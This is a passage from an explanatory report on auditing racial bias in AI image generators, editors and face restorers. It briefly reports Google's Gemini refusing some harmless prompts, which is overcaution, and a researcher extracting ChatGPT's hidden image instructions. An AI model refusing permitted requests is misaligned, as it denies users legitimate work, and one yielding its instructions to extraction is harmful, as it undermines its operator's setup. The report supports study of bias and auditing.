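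Trends measured by software need human checks. Software measured a shrinking attractiveness gap between generated and real faces with newer models from OpenAI and Midjourney, but people who rated a sample of the pictures saw little change for OpenAI and a growing gap for Midjourney.

### What an outside audit cannot separate

Even a perfect count would not identify the cause of an imbalance. Alvero and colleagues point out that each new release changes the training data, tuning, filtering and architecture at once. An outside auditor sees only the combined result of these and several other stages:

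| Stage | How it could make faces whiter | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | Most show white people | Race labels for the photographs |
| Captions | Writers mention race mainly for people who aren't white | Prompts that match the captions |
| Text encoder | It links "doctor" more closely with white people | Editing or replacing the encoder |
| Guidance | It exaggerates what the prompt suggests | Changing only the guidance scale |
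| Later tuning | It rewards pictures of white people | The model before and after tuning |
| Prompt rewriting | A language model adds details that imply a white person | The rewritten prompts |

Two companies' models could get the same audit results even if one reproduced the racial makeup of training photographs that mostly showed white people, and the other learned from more diverse photographs but used a strong guidance setting, which made its output less varied. Only the second company could make its images more diverse by lowering the guidance.

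Models such as Stable Diffusion work on a compressed version of the picture. Smith and colleagues argue that this compression may also contribute to bias by discarding details of underrepresented groups, such as particular skin tones. Qiu's experiments with neural compressors make this plausible at very low bitrates, but Smith and colleagues do not measure the effect in an image generator.

Open models allow better tests. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models, four of which use a large language model to interpret the prompt. It used 1,024 prompts, with ten pictures for each, and found a stronger demographic skew in those four than in the others. The two groups also differ in size, training data and much else, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the language model causes the stronger skew.

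Park and colleagues' more useful experiment changed one part of the same model, the system prompt. This is a fixed set of instructions that comes with each language model and guides how it interprets what the user writes. When the researchers removed these instructions, neutral job prompts had weaker associations with gender before the generator had drawn anything. When they replaced the instructions with ones written to avoid stereotypes, the same generator produced more diverse pictures.

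This shows that a hidden instruction can affect who appears in a picture, but most of the detailed evidence concerns gender. The paper also reports that the demographic traits in the model's interpretation of a prompt matched those in the picture 64% of the time. That is weak support on its own, because if the interpretations and the pictures were each 80% male but otherwise unrelated, they would agree on gender 68% of the time.

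### Gemini in February 2024

Google's Gemini app is the clearest case of a company deliberately changing the racial mix of generated images, and it erred in the opposite direction from PULSE. In February 2024, it drew racially diverse people in historical scenes where they should have been white. Google stopped the app from generating people and published an explanation by a senior vice president, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024).

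Google had launched the feature three weeks earlier, using the image model Imagen 2. Raghavan wrote that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want to see players of only one ethnicity. The tuning failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts.

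Judging by Google's account, the diversity of Imagen 2's pictures came from choices Google made when it built the product. Such choices can hide or reverse the underlying model's imbalance, so an auditor who saw only the pictures might have concluded instead that the model had learned from unusually diverse photographs. Raghavan doesn't explain what "tuned" meant in practice. Google could have trained the model further, rewritten users' prompts, or done both, though he doesn't mention rewriting.

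OpenAI's use of prompt rewriting is better documented. *ChatGPT image bias*, published in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), traces it to July 2022, when OpenAI announced a change to how DALL·E 2 handled prompts that described people without giving their race or gender. In December 2023, the researcher Derek Leben extracted instructions from ChatGPT that told it to add gender and ancestry to image descriptions and to choose among ancestries with "EQUAL probability". Leben and Vincent Conitzer reported that the rule was gone a month later.

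While such a rule is in force, an audit of neutral prompts mostly measures the effect of that rule. If the rule listed five ancestries and the generator followed it exactly, each would make up 20% of the people depicted, whatever the training photographs showed. Audits before and after the rule disappeared could give very different results for the same generator.

Prompt rewriting is also one of the few stages an outsider can sometimes inspect. Popular AI notes that one of OpenAI's programming interfaces returns the revised prompt along with the picture. An auditor could count how often the revision adds a race, then analyse the remaining pictures separately. Balestri accessed both models through programming interfaces, so people using the ChatGPT or Gemini apps may have seen a different mix.

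### Comparing pictures with training captions

Stable Diffusion offers a rare chance to look further back, because its training set, LAION, was public. LAION is a collection of pictures from the web, each with the text that accompanied it. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, used it to ask whether the model exaggerates the imbalances in its data. They studied gender in 62 occupations, with four prompts for each and 500 pictures per prompt. For each occupation they calculated:

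amplification = |% women in the output − 50| − |% women in the training pictures − 50|

A positive result means the generated pictures are further from an even split than the training pictures. For each job, the study first took 500 training pictures whose captions mentioned it, and found an average amplification of 12.57 percentage points. For example, women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10% of those the model generated.

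People mention gender in captions more often when it goes against expectations. Training captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but 30% of the male ones. If 25 of 100 mechanics in the training set were women, removing the pictures whose captions state a gender would leave eight women and about 52 men, so women would make up 13% of the rest. The prompt "a mechanic" resembles the remaining captions, so a model that perfectly matched the pictures paired with them would draw women 13% of the time. It would seem to amplify the imbalance when compared with the full training set, where 25% of the mechanics are women.

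Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions that were progressively closer to the prompts:

| Comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the job | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

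The last figure understates the model's amplification because many of those captions state a gender, which the model followed. With only captions that don't state one, amplification was 2.05 points, which is still small. Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing short prompts with captions that contain more information. Some may remain, and the study can't separate the effect of the text encoder, CLIP, whose own training data is not public.

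Users who type "a mechanic" see the same shortage of women whether the model exaggerated its data or learned from captions that treat men as the default. The difference matters to the developer, who could rewrite the captions, if they are at fault, without collecting new photographs.

The same mechanism could affect the race of the people in generated images. If captions say "a Black doctor" but call a white doctor just "a doctor", a prompt that doesn't mention race will draw on pictures with a higher share of white people than the full training set. This is consistent with research cited by Balestri, which shows that CLIP applies the label "person" more readily to white faces and marks race for others. But Seshadri and colleagues measured only gender, and nobody seems to have repeated their full comparison for race.

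In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to label nearly 200 million people in an earlier LAION collection by perceived gender and race. About 28% were labeled white, roughly four times the share labeled Black, the next largest group. More than half had no clear racial label.

For each of several thousand words, such as "sailor", the researchers then compared how often the training pictures paired with that word showed women with how often two early versions of Stable Diffusion drew women for it. The training data predicted 63–64% of the variation between words. This shows that the data strongly influences which words produce women, but it doesn't measure whether the models amplify the data's imbalances. The data would predict 100% of the variation even for a model that doubled every imbalance.

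Girrbach and colleagues call their results on race inconclusive because too few captions paired these words with people who weren't white. Roos and colleagues also consider the baseline bias in LAION-5B, the larger collection behind Stable Diffusion, hard to estimate because captions and prompts are worded so differently.

The labels do show racial associations in the data. Among pictures whose captions contained words about crime, the share of Black people was 51% higher than in the whole collection, and the share of Middle Eastern people was three times as high. *BiasIG* argues that if minorities were merely scarce in the training data, models should draw too few of them in every context, but the models it tested linked groups to particular roles and traits. Pictures with crime-related captions are one source from which a model could learn such links. To find out how much of the racial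 skew comes from these associations, researchers could generate pictures from LAION's captions and compare their racial mix with Girrbach's labels. Seshadri and colleagues made a similar comparison for gender.

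## Audits of photo editing and face restoration

When a model edits or restores an existing photograph, an auditor can check whether the person still looks the same by comparing the result with the original. The auditor therefore does not have to choose between a census and the training data as a reference.

Reface's *Combating whitewashing in Restyle* reports that the Ukrainian company's Restyle feature, which redraws users' photographs with Stable Diffusion, was giving some people lighter skin. Reface responded by estimating skin colour more accurately and adjusting the commands it sent to the model. The company warned that it could not guarantee the right skin tone every time, because Stable Diffusion is "kind of a black box".

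### What to compare

A paired audit applies the same edit to photographs of people from several groups, measures how much each photograph changes, and compares the average change between groups. Jain and colleagues tested a Snapchat lens this way, using only twelve faces. Auditors can choose from several measures of change, each of which misses some kinds of change.

| Measure | Who or what measures it | What it can miss |
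|---|---|---|
| Change in skin tone | Raters, or a program that reads the colours | Whether the skin changed or only the light |
| Change in perceived race | Raters or a classifier | Lightening that leaves a person in the same category |
| Identity similarity | Face-recognition software | Changes the software ignores, which may include lighter skin |
| Success of the edit | Raters or an AI model | Everything else that changed |
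| Unrequested changes | A checklist of features, before and after | Any feature that is not on the checklist |

No single measure is enough. An editor that returned every photograph untouched would preserve everyone's race perfectly and be useless.

### Portraits edited into executives and cleaners

*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight editors: FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Edit. It used 84 portraits from FairFace, one for each combination of seven racial categories, two genders and six age bands. Each editor applied 20 prompts to each portrait, producing 5,040 images in total.

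None of the twenty prompts mentioned race, skin colour or gender. Ten gave the person an occupation, such as senior executive, surgeon, housekeeper or fashion model. The other ten described a vulnerability or a situation, such as using a wheelchair, being thirty years older or receiving free food.

Two AI models, Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview and GPT-5-mini, compared each picture with its original and gave scores from 1 to 5. For skin tone, 3 meant no change and higher scores meant lighter skin. For race, 1 meant no change, and the researchers counted a score of 3 ("ambiguous") or higher as a change.

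Skin came out lighter in 62–71% of the edited pictures, depending on the editor. The rate was 72–75% for portraits of Indian and Black people, 54% for those of East Asian people and 44% for those of white people. Perceived race changed in 14% of the pictures made from portraits of Indian people and in 1% of those made from portraits of white people.

The table shows how often each editor changed perceived race, by the race of the person in the original.

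| Editor | White | East Asian | Southeast Asian | Latino | Black | Middle Eastern | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1.3% | 9.6% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 16.7% | 17.9% | 18.5% |
| Step1X-Edit | 0.0% | 1.7% | 3.8% | 11.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen-Edit | 1.7% | 5.4% | 15.8% | 14.2% | 6.7% | 12.1% | 8.8% |

White portraits had the lowest rate of race change with every editor, while the order of the other groups varied.

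Step1X-Edit changed the subject's race least often overall, in 8.0% of its pictures, compared with 9.2% for Qwen-Edit and 13.4% for FLUX.2-dev. But it also made little or none of the requested edit in 21.6% of its pictures, compared with 3.0% for Qwen-Edit. If race never changed in those failed edits, Step1X-Edit's rate among the remaining pictures was about 10.2%, higher than Qwen-Edit's 9.5%.

### Twelve portraits per race, and judges who knew the race

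Each racial category has only 12 portraits, and each portrait accounts for 60 pictures. Two Indian portraits that changed race every time would alone produce an Indian rate of 17%, above the 14% that Seo and colleagues found. The gap between white people and everyone else is harder to attribute to a few unusual portraits, because all six other groups had higher rates than the white group.

The AI judges received the original person's race, gender and age along with the pictures, though this information could easily have been withheld. A judge told that a portrait shows a Black woman may be more likely to report skin lightening.

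The way Seo and colleagues combined the two judges' scores also inflates the reported lightening. When the scores differed by one, they averaged them and rounded up. A picture scored 3 (no change) by one judge and 4 (slightly lighter) by the other counted as lighter, but a picture with scores of 3 and 2 (slightly darker) counted as unchanged. Likewise, scores of 2 and 3 for race counted as a change of race. Since the rule applied to every group, it explains the high overall rates better than the gaps between groups.

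To check the AI judges' scores, 30 people recruited online rated the same 500 edited portraits, with three people rating each one. The AI judges' average skin-tone scores for the three editors ranged from 3.46 to 3.64, and the human averages from 3.18 to 3.22, so people saw only about a third as much lightening. Seo and colleagues call the two sets of scores "broadly similar", which is fair for race but not for skin tone.

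The human raters confirmed that skin tone changed by different amounts for different races (p < 0.001), and that white portraits differed from the rest (p = 0.020). However, those tests assume independent observations, and the pictures show only 84 people. The disparity is probably real, but the claim that editors lighten two thirds of all portraits is much less certain.

Seo and colleagues argue that because the prompts never mention race, any shift must come from the model's associations between roles and demographic groups. Their test can't establish this because it included no neutral edits for comparison. If "give the person a blue shirt" lightened skin as often as "present the person as a senior executive", the role would not explain the lightening.

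### Describing the person in the prompt

As a remedy, Seo and colleagues had Gemini describe seven visible features of each original image, including skin tone, nose, lips and hair, and added the description to the start of the prompt. The description of one Black woman began "Maintain the person's deep brown skin with warm undertones". They avoided racial labels in case these triggered stereotypes.

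For FLUX.2-dev, they report that the average race-change score fell by 1.48 points for Black portraits, 1.23 for Indian ones and 0.06 for white ones. These figures can't describe a representative set of edits. The average score before the remedy was 1.62 and the lowest possible score is 1, so the average could fall by at most 0.62, but the reported reductions average 0.87 over seven groups of nearly equal size. The reductions may cover only the pictures that had gone wrong before the remedy, in which case the typical benefit is smaller.

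The descriptions also made the editors follow instructions less well, lowering the score for edit success by 0.43 points on average. And the people whose photographs the editor gets wrong have to supply the descriptions themselves. Reface's fix avoids this because the company adjusts the commands.

Seo and colleagues note that a prompt's success doesn't show what caused the drift. They add that finding the cause would take experiments that vary the training data, the later tuning and the way the model generates pictures.

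### Brighter picture or whiter person?

White portraits also came out lighter 44% of the time, so part of the effect may be general brightening. A prompt for an executive or a fashion model could easily lead to studio lighting, and lighting alone can change apparent skin colour a good deal. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), a set of 16,256 labelled photographs, includes two of Barack Obama in which his skin tone differs because of the lighting, and its makers cite them as a reason to label ethnicity rather than skin tone.

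Uniform brightening can also look like unequal treatment. Suppose an editor makes every part of a picture 30% brighter. Here is what happens to two invented patches of skin on the scales for lightness (L*) and individual typology angle (ITA):

| | Darker skin | Lighter skin |
|---|---|---|
| L* before and after | 35 → 39.7 | 70 → 77.9 |
| ITA before and after | −40° → −28° | 51° → 58° |

The lighter patch gains more on L*, but on ITA the darker patch gains almost twice as much as the lighter one. An auditor could therefore find bias in either direction, depending on the scale, even if the editing tool treated every pixel alike.

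Ratings of race have a similar asymmetry. In brighter light, an Indian person may start to look racially ambiguous, which was enough to count as a change, while a white person still looks white. But brightening would not alter anyone's features, and in the examples that Seo and colleagues describe, an Indian man edited into a surgeon has a narrower nose and a Black woman edited into an executive has different hair texture. These examples show that brightening isn't the whole explanation, but because Seo and colleagues selected them, they don't show how much of the change is left to explain.

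As the most direct control for brightness, an auditor could brighten the 84 originals in ordinary photo software, mix them with the AI-edited pictures, and have the same raters judge them all without knowing which was which. Brightness would account for most of the 14% if raters saw a change of race in 12% of the brightened Indian portraits, and for almost none of it if they saw one in only 1%. To find a realistic amount of brightening, the auditor could photograph people beside a grey card, run the photos through the AI editors with edits that leave the card in the picture, and measure how much the card lightens.

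Measuring hue would also help. Thong (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, measures the lightness of skin separately from its hue angle, which runs from red to yellow. Extra light of the same colour raises the lightness but doesn't change the hue angle, so a shift in hue means that something besides brightness changed, possibly the colour of the light. Software that separates skin colour from lighting has the bias that Zeng and Kalantari describe, so its estimates can't settle whether the skin colour or the lighting changed.

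### A million pictures of celebrities

Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, seem to reach a more reassuring conclusion. They tested six editors, including Google's Nano Banana, ByteDance's SeedEdit 3.0 and Qwen-Edit, and evaluated about a million pictures. Each session made four successive changes to a celebrity's photograph, such as adding round glasses, adding a bucket hat and then swapping the hat twice. The instructions covered hair, accessories and the direction of the head.

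To compare scores by skin tone, the researchers used 517 photographs from CelebSET, which labels people as light- or dark-skinned. They measured the gap between the two groups as a Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one group's scores would have to move, on average, to match the other's. They treated a gap above 3 points on a 100-point scale as prominent.

Nair and colleagues tested six editors on four sets of edits (hair, accessories, head position and a mixture), which gave 24 comparisons by skin tone. The gap exceeded 3 points in only two comparisons when they measured how well the editors carried out the instructions, but in 20 when they counted unrequested changes.

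Dark-skinned men usually fared worst. For every 100 instructions to edit a dark-skinned man's hair, five of the six editors made between 32 and 50 unrequested changes, compared with 15 to 29 for the next-worst group. The sixth, FLUX.1-dev, made more than 100, but its developers built it mainly to generate pictures, and it did badly on almost everything.

Some of these changes may be labelling errors. The counts come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which labelled eight features in each picture before and after the edit. In a test, it disagreed with human annotators on about 20% of labels, whereas unrequested changes made up only 2–4% of labels for the five better editors. A labelling error creates a false change only when Gemini doesn't repeat it in both pictures. Gemini did especially badly on hair that was neither clearly straight nor clearly curly, such as a buzz cut. If more of the dark-skinned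 men had such hair, their counts would include more false changes. Nair and colleagues tested Gemini on equal numbers of light- and dark-skinned men and women, so they could check this by reporting its accuracy for each group.

They also measured how much of a person's identity survived:

identity loss = average over the four edits of (starting similarity − similarity after the edit) / starting similarity

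Face-recognition software measures the similarity by comparing the picture with other photographs of the same celebrity. Only FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Edit had prominent gaps by skin tone. FLUX.1-dev was worse for dark-skinned people, but Qwen-Edit's largest losses were for light-skinned women in three of the four sets.

Recognition software can itself be biased. To test for this, Nair and colleagues checked the unedited photographs, found similar scores for every group, and concluded that any bias in identity must come from the editors. But they had already discarded every CelebSET photograph that scored 0.85 or less, which largely guarantees similar scores. The check also didn't test how the software handles edited faces.

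Small samples are a further problem. *Envisage* (2026), which presents an editor that previews cosmetic surgery, reports an average identity similarity of 0.793 for tone 7 on the Monk scale and 0.876 for tones 5 and 6. The lower average, for the darker skin tone, is based on only four cases, which the paper says are too few to support a claim.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

| | Seo and colleagues | Nair and colleagues, by skin tone |
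|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 84 FairFace portraits, 12 per racial category | 517 photographs of 68 celebrities, 31 of them dark-skinned |
| Edits | A new role or situation, one edit per picture | Hair, accessories and head position, four edits in a row |
| Skin tone and race after editing | Rated by AI models and people | Not measured |
| Identity | Not measured with recognition software | Measured |
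| Unrequested changes | Race, gender, age and skin tone | Hair, facial hair, hats, glasses and head position |

Nair and colleagues report low bias in whether the editor added the correct hat. Seo and colleagues publish no such comparison by race. Both studies do examine unrequested changes, and both find more of them for people with darker skin.

The studies looked for different changes, though. Nair and colleagues' checklist covered hair, accessories and pose but not skin tone, so an editor could turn a dark-skinned man pale and still receive a perfect score. Their results therefore neither support nor contradict the finding that editors lighten skin.

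The type of edit may also affect how much a model lightens skin. Turning someone into a surgeon can change the setting, clothes and lighting, while adding glasses needs to change only a small part of the picture, so the first edit would probably lighten skin more. Models may also preserve famous faces better if their training data included many photographs of those people.

Nair and colleagues have released their pictures, so anyone could measure skin tone in them without running an editor again. The hat and glasses edits would be particularly useful because they should leave the background unchanged. If a face got lighter but the wall behind it didn't, that would be good evidence against the explanation that the editor had simply brightened the whole picture.

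### Face restoration

Restoration models repair faces in blurred, noisy or heavily compressed photographs. When the damage is severe, they have to invent detail, as PULSE did.

Developers of face-restoration models have warned about racial bias for years. *Towards Real-World Blind Face Restoration with Generative Facial Prior* (2021), which introduced the restorer GFPGAN, says that it works well on most dark-skinned faces because it uses features of the damaged picture as well as a trained GAN. But GFPGAN may get the colour of a face wrong in a grey-scale photograph, which has too little colour information, and this is a serious limitation for anyone restoring old family pictures.

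*Survey on Deep Face Restoration* (2023) warns that restored faces of people who aren't white may take on white features. *Towards Unsupervised Blind Face Restoration using Diffusion Prior* (2024) says its own models are likely to inherit the ethnic imbalance of FFHQ and CelebA-HQ. These warnings are reasonable, but they don't measure how often such errors occur.

In *F-Bench*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2024) recruited 180 people to rate generated, customised and restored faces. The restored faces were 4,023 pictures from nine models, including GFPGAN, CodeFormer and DiffBIR, and participants scored each for quality and for how well it kept the person's identity. Liu and colleagues break the results down by age and gender but not by ethnicity, even though they added Asian faces to the test photographs. Restored pictures of men scored higher than those of women on both measures. The researchers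 suggest that restoration models are more biased than generators because restoration models learn from smaller datasets, but they did not test this.

Other work on restoration has the same gap or measures something else. *Analyzing and Combating Attribute Bias for Face Restoration* (2023) notes that restorers can drastically change a person's apparent age or gender. *FaiResGAN* presents a restorer designed to preserve ethnicity as well, and reports that its pictures did well in a preference study with 40 participants. But people can prefer a restored face that has the wrong ethnicity, especially if they don't know what the person looked like. *Addressing Racial Bias in AI-Driven Photo Restoration* argues that common models push the skin tone, texture and bone structure of African faces toward European norms. It blames the scarcity of African faces in FFHQ and CelebA, and proposes further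 training on 5,000 public-domain heritage photographs.

The best controlled evidence comes from studies of upsampling, which is only one part of restoration. When Laszkiewicz and colleagues trained upsamplers on mostly white data, the models gave faces from underrepresented groups considerably lighter skin, and some also failed to reproduce bindis. Ohayon and colleagues tested eleven methods, including GFPGAN, CodeFormer and DiffBIR, but they had no separate group for Black people, so their results can't show how those methods perform on Black people's faces.

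There is little evidence on how well current face restoration models work for people of different races. F-Bench may offer the easiest way to get more, because 2,016 of its restored pictures come from photographs that the researchers damaged on purpose, so each has an undamaged original. If those originals were labeled by race, the existing identity ratings could be used for a paired audit, at least for the groups with enough people in them.

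## The case for demographic audits

Inaccurate generated faces can harm both groups and individuals. Repeatedly seeing pictures that leave out Black professionals can change what viewers expect a professional to look like, and an invented face used in a criminal investigation can bring suspicion on anyone who resembles it. Counting faces by race helps with the harm to groups but does much less for the person who resembles the picture.

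### How AI pictures affect viewers

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment on how skewed AI pictures affect viewers' judgements. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. In each of 100 trials, participants saw photographs of six real people, a man and a woman from each of three groups (white, Asian and Black), and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at the AI pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. The 100 participants included a control group that looked at fractals instead of the AI pictures.

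| Person chosen | Before AI pictures | After AI pictures | Before fractals | After fractals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% | 20.5% | 19.7% |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 17.1% |

Participants chose white men 5.8 percentage points more often after seeing the AI pictures and 1.1 points less often after seeing the fractals. The difference is about 7 points, or 0.46 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a small to medium effect. The confidence interval runs from 1 to 13 points, so the pictures probably had an effect, but it could be tiny or large.

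A drop in choices of Asian women accounted for more than half of the increase. Choices of white people of either sex rose from 47.3% to 52.6%, and choices of men of any race from 53.7% to 58.4%. The experiment can't separate the effect of race from that of gender, because most of the AI pictures showed white men.

According to the paper, the question put to participants has no definitive right answer, so the result shows that their answers shifted toward what the pictures showed, not that they made more mistakes. Participants answered right after seeing pictures that the researchers had described as showing financial managers, so some may have guessed what the study was about. The researchers did not test them again later, so the study does not show how long the effect lasts.

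The control group saw fractals, not a diverse set of managers, so the experiment can't show how a diverse set would affect viewers. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024) reports that inclusive portrayals in popular media reduced viewers' biases, at least in the short term, but AI-generated pictures may not have the same effect.

Viewers may not discount pictures even when they know them to be skewed. In another experiment in the feedback-loop paper, participants estimated how many dots in a moving cloud were going right, and worked with algorithms that were accurate, biased or noisy. The biased algorithm made their estimates more biased by about as much as the accurate one made them more accurate, yet participants thought that the biased one had influenced them less. The experiment used dots rather than faces, but people who underestimate an influence are less able to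 correct for it.

### Harm to a particular person

In January 2026, after a masked agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed a civilian in Minnesota, people online asked the chatbot Grok to remove the mask from a picture of the agent. The picture didn't show the covered part of the face, so Grok generated a made-up version of it. A reverse image search on the result led people to Steve Grove, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, who was not the agent.

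Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Identification*, tested how closely AI-completed faces resemble the real person. They cut away the lower half of 400 portraits, 100 each of Black, white, East Asian and South Asian people, and had ChatGPT and Gemini complete them. Face-recognition software then scored each result's similarity to the original on a scale from −1 to 1. ChatGPT's pictures averaged 0.34 and Gemini's 0.52, compared with 0.71 for two photographs of the same person and 0.04 for photographs of two different people of the same race and gender.

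Accuracy also differed by race, though not in the pattern one would expect from PULSE. Gemini's accuracy was about 0.04 lower for East Asian faces than for the other groups, and ChatGPT did better on South Asian faces. Neither model was unusually accurate or inaccurate on Black faces. Cooper and Farid leave the cause open. The training data may be responsible, or the upper half of the face may reveal more about the rest in some groups than in others. The recognition software could also give some groups higher scores for the same degree of likeness. The finished pictures alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

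These gaps are small compared with the shortfall that affected every group. Even Gemini's average was 0.19 below the score for two real photographs of the same person, and that difference is nearly five times the gap between East Asian faces and the rest.

Cooper and Farid also digitally removed real masks from photographs of 91 US senators and compared the results with the senators' official portraits. They set the face-recognition software so that only one in a million pairs of strangers would match. At that setting, it failed to match 45–52% of the unmasked faces with the right senator, depending on the program. The setting is still too lax for a large search, because it would wrongly match about 100 strangers among 100 million photographs. Each attempt at unmasking also produces a different face. When ChatGPT unmasked the same senator 100 times, the match scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54.

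Police departments have also used faces predicted from DNA. In 2020 a California detective asked for a face that a company had predicted from crime-scene DNA to be run through face-recognition software, according to the digital-rights group EFF. Futurism's *Cops Upload Image of Suspect Generated From DNA* (2022) reported that Canadian police published a DNA-based portrait of a suspect and deleted it after mass criticism. The AI Incident Database lists the Canadian case as one that reportedly reinforced racial profiling.

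Detectives in Goodyear, Arizona, released a photorealistic AI portrait based on witness statements. *Ariz. Police Department Using Artificial Intelligence-Generated Images to Help Catch Suspects* compares the portrait to a traditional artist's sketch, and the police there call such pictures investigative tools, not grounds for an arrest. But a photorealistic picture may persuade people more than a pencil sketch, because it doesn't show which features the witness described and which the software added. In League City, Texas, officers used a design program with AI features to sharpen a blurry booking photo before publishing it, according to Police1's *Texas police review AI use after edited mugshot draws scrutiny*.

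A false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen recent wrongful arrests linked to face recognition. That count covers face recognition in general, not generated faces specifically, but a generated face is a worse starting point for a search than a poor photograph of the right person.

A police force can use a demographic audit to learn which groups' faces a tool gets wrong most often, but it would protect individuals better if it stopped using the tool's pictures to identify people, whatever the audit's results.

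### What happened after Gender Shades

The best evidence that audits change companies' behaviour comes from audits of software that classifies faces. *Gender Shades* (2018) tested how well commercial programs recognised the gender of people with lighter and darker skin, and named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) ran the same benchmark on the three companies' products again in August 2018.

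Microsoft, IBM and Face++ all released new versions within seven months of the Gender Shades audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Buolamwini and Raji also tested Amazon and Kairos, which were not in Gender Shades. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%.

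The comparison is limited because Buolamwini and Raji had no earlier scores for Amazon and Kairos, which may also have been improving or may have started from a worse position. Five companies are also a small sample. But the named companies improved quickly, and they improved most on the group that the audit had shown they served worst, so the publicity very likely contributed.

The Gender Shades precedent applies only partly to generators. A gender classifier's output can be checked against a right answer for every photograph, and no company would defend getting a third of darker-skinned women wrong. A single generated picture of a white man for "a lawyer" is not an error. The problem appears only across many pictures, and a company can dispute what the mix should have been. Audits of photo editing and restoration are closer to Gender Shades because the output can be checked against the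 original photograph.

Public criticism of image generators has also had mixed results. Researchers published large audits of Stable Diffusion in 2023, yet *Newer Is Not Fairer* found a slightly higher share of white faces in version 3 Medium than in version 1.5. Google responded to skewed output but overcorrected. A published score gives a company a reason to act, but its engineers still have to work out what to change.

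### What each kind of access can show

How much an auditor can learn about causes depends on what the company lets them change.

| What the auditor can use | Test | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished pictures only | Send neutral prompts and count the faces | The size and direction of the skew | Every possible cause |
| Prompt rewriting that the auditor can see or switch off | Run the same prompts with and without it | The effect of this part of the product layer | Where the remaining skew comes from |
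| The model's weights | Vary guidance or truncation, or run several reconstruction methods on one generator | The effect of generation settings and the reconstruction objective | Why the model learned what it did |
| Training data, and the means to retrain | Change the racial mix but not the number of photographs, then train several architectures on the same photographs | The effects of the racial mix and of the architecture | Whether the results hold for a much larger model |

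An invented example shows how much a count of finished pictures can miss. Suppose a company measures the share of Black faces at four points in its system:

| Point in the system | Black share |
|---|---|
| Training photographs | 12% |
| Model without guidance | 9% |
| Model at its usual guidance scale | 4% |
| Finished product, with prompt rewriting | 10% |

An outside auditor would measure a Black share of 10% and, if the company had published the 12% share in its training data, conclude that the model roughly reproduced its data. In fact, the model and its guidance together cut the share to 4%, and the rewriting raised it to 10%. Another company that licensed the same model without the rewriting would get 4%.

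With access to the model's weights, the auditor could find the drop from 9% to 4% in an afternoon. The drop from 12% to 9% is harder to explain. The network's design, the length of training and the wording of the captions could all contribute, and separating their effects would require retraining the model.

The retraining test has to avoid the flaw in the upsampler benchmark by Laszkiewicz and colleagues, whose balanced and skewed training sets differed in size. Both sets should contain the same number of photographs, and both models should train for the same number of passes. Repeating each run from different random starting points would show how much the racial mix of the output varies by chance. To test architecture, the auditor keeps one set of photographs and swaps the network. If training data and architecture interact, as they did for those upsamplers, the auditor has to report results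 for every combination.

Cost limits even the simplest audits. Mucher and colleagues tested the fast, cheap versions of three models instead of the better, more expensive ones, so their results may not hold for the versions that paying customers use most.

### Why a working remedy does not reveal the cause

A successful fix doesn't prove what caused the bias, though engineers often assume it does. If adding photographs of Black people to the training data makes the output more diverse, it doesn't follow that the data was the problem.

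Suppose two companies' generators each draw 5% Black faces, and both companies want 14%. Company A trained its model on photographs that were 5% Black. Company B's photographs were 14% Black, but a strong guidance setting cut the share to 5%. Either company can reach its target by adding the word "Black" to about 9.5% of its prompts:

0.095 + 0.905 × 0.05 ≈ 0.14

The fix works equally well for both because it bypasses the model's default behavior. Smith and colleagues call this kind of prompt editing a superficial patch, since the bias can return wherever someone uses the model without it.

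New data could also work for Company B, even though its original data didn't cause the skew. Going from 14% to 5% divides the odds of a Black face by about three. If guidance always reduces the odds by that factor, Company B could train on photographs that are one third Black and generate 14% Black faces. That would be good evidence that new data can offset the skew, but not that the original data caused it.

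A change is a useful test of cause only if the rival explanations predict different results. Turning guidance off meets that condition here, because it would raise only Company B's share. It also costs almost nothing, so a company should try it before paying for new photographs.

### How many pictures an audit needs

Small groups need large samples. To compare two sources, such as a model's output and its training photographs, an auditor can estimate the number of pictures needed from each with this formula:

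n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

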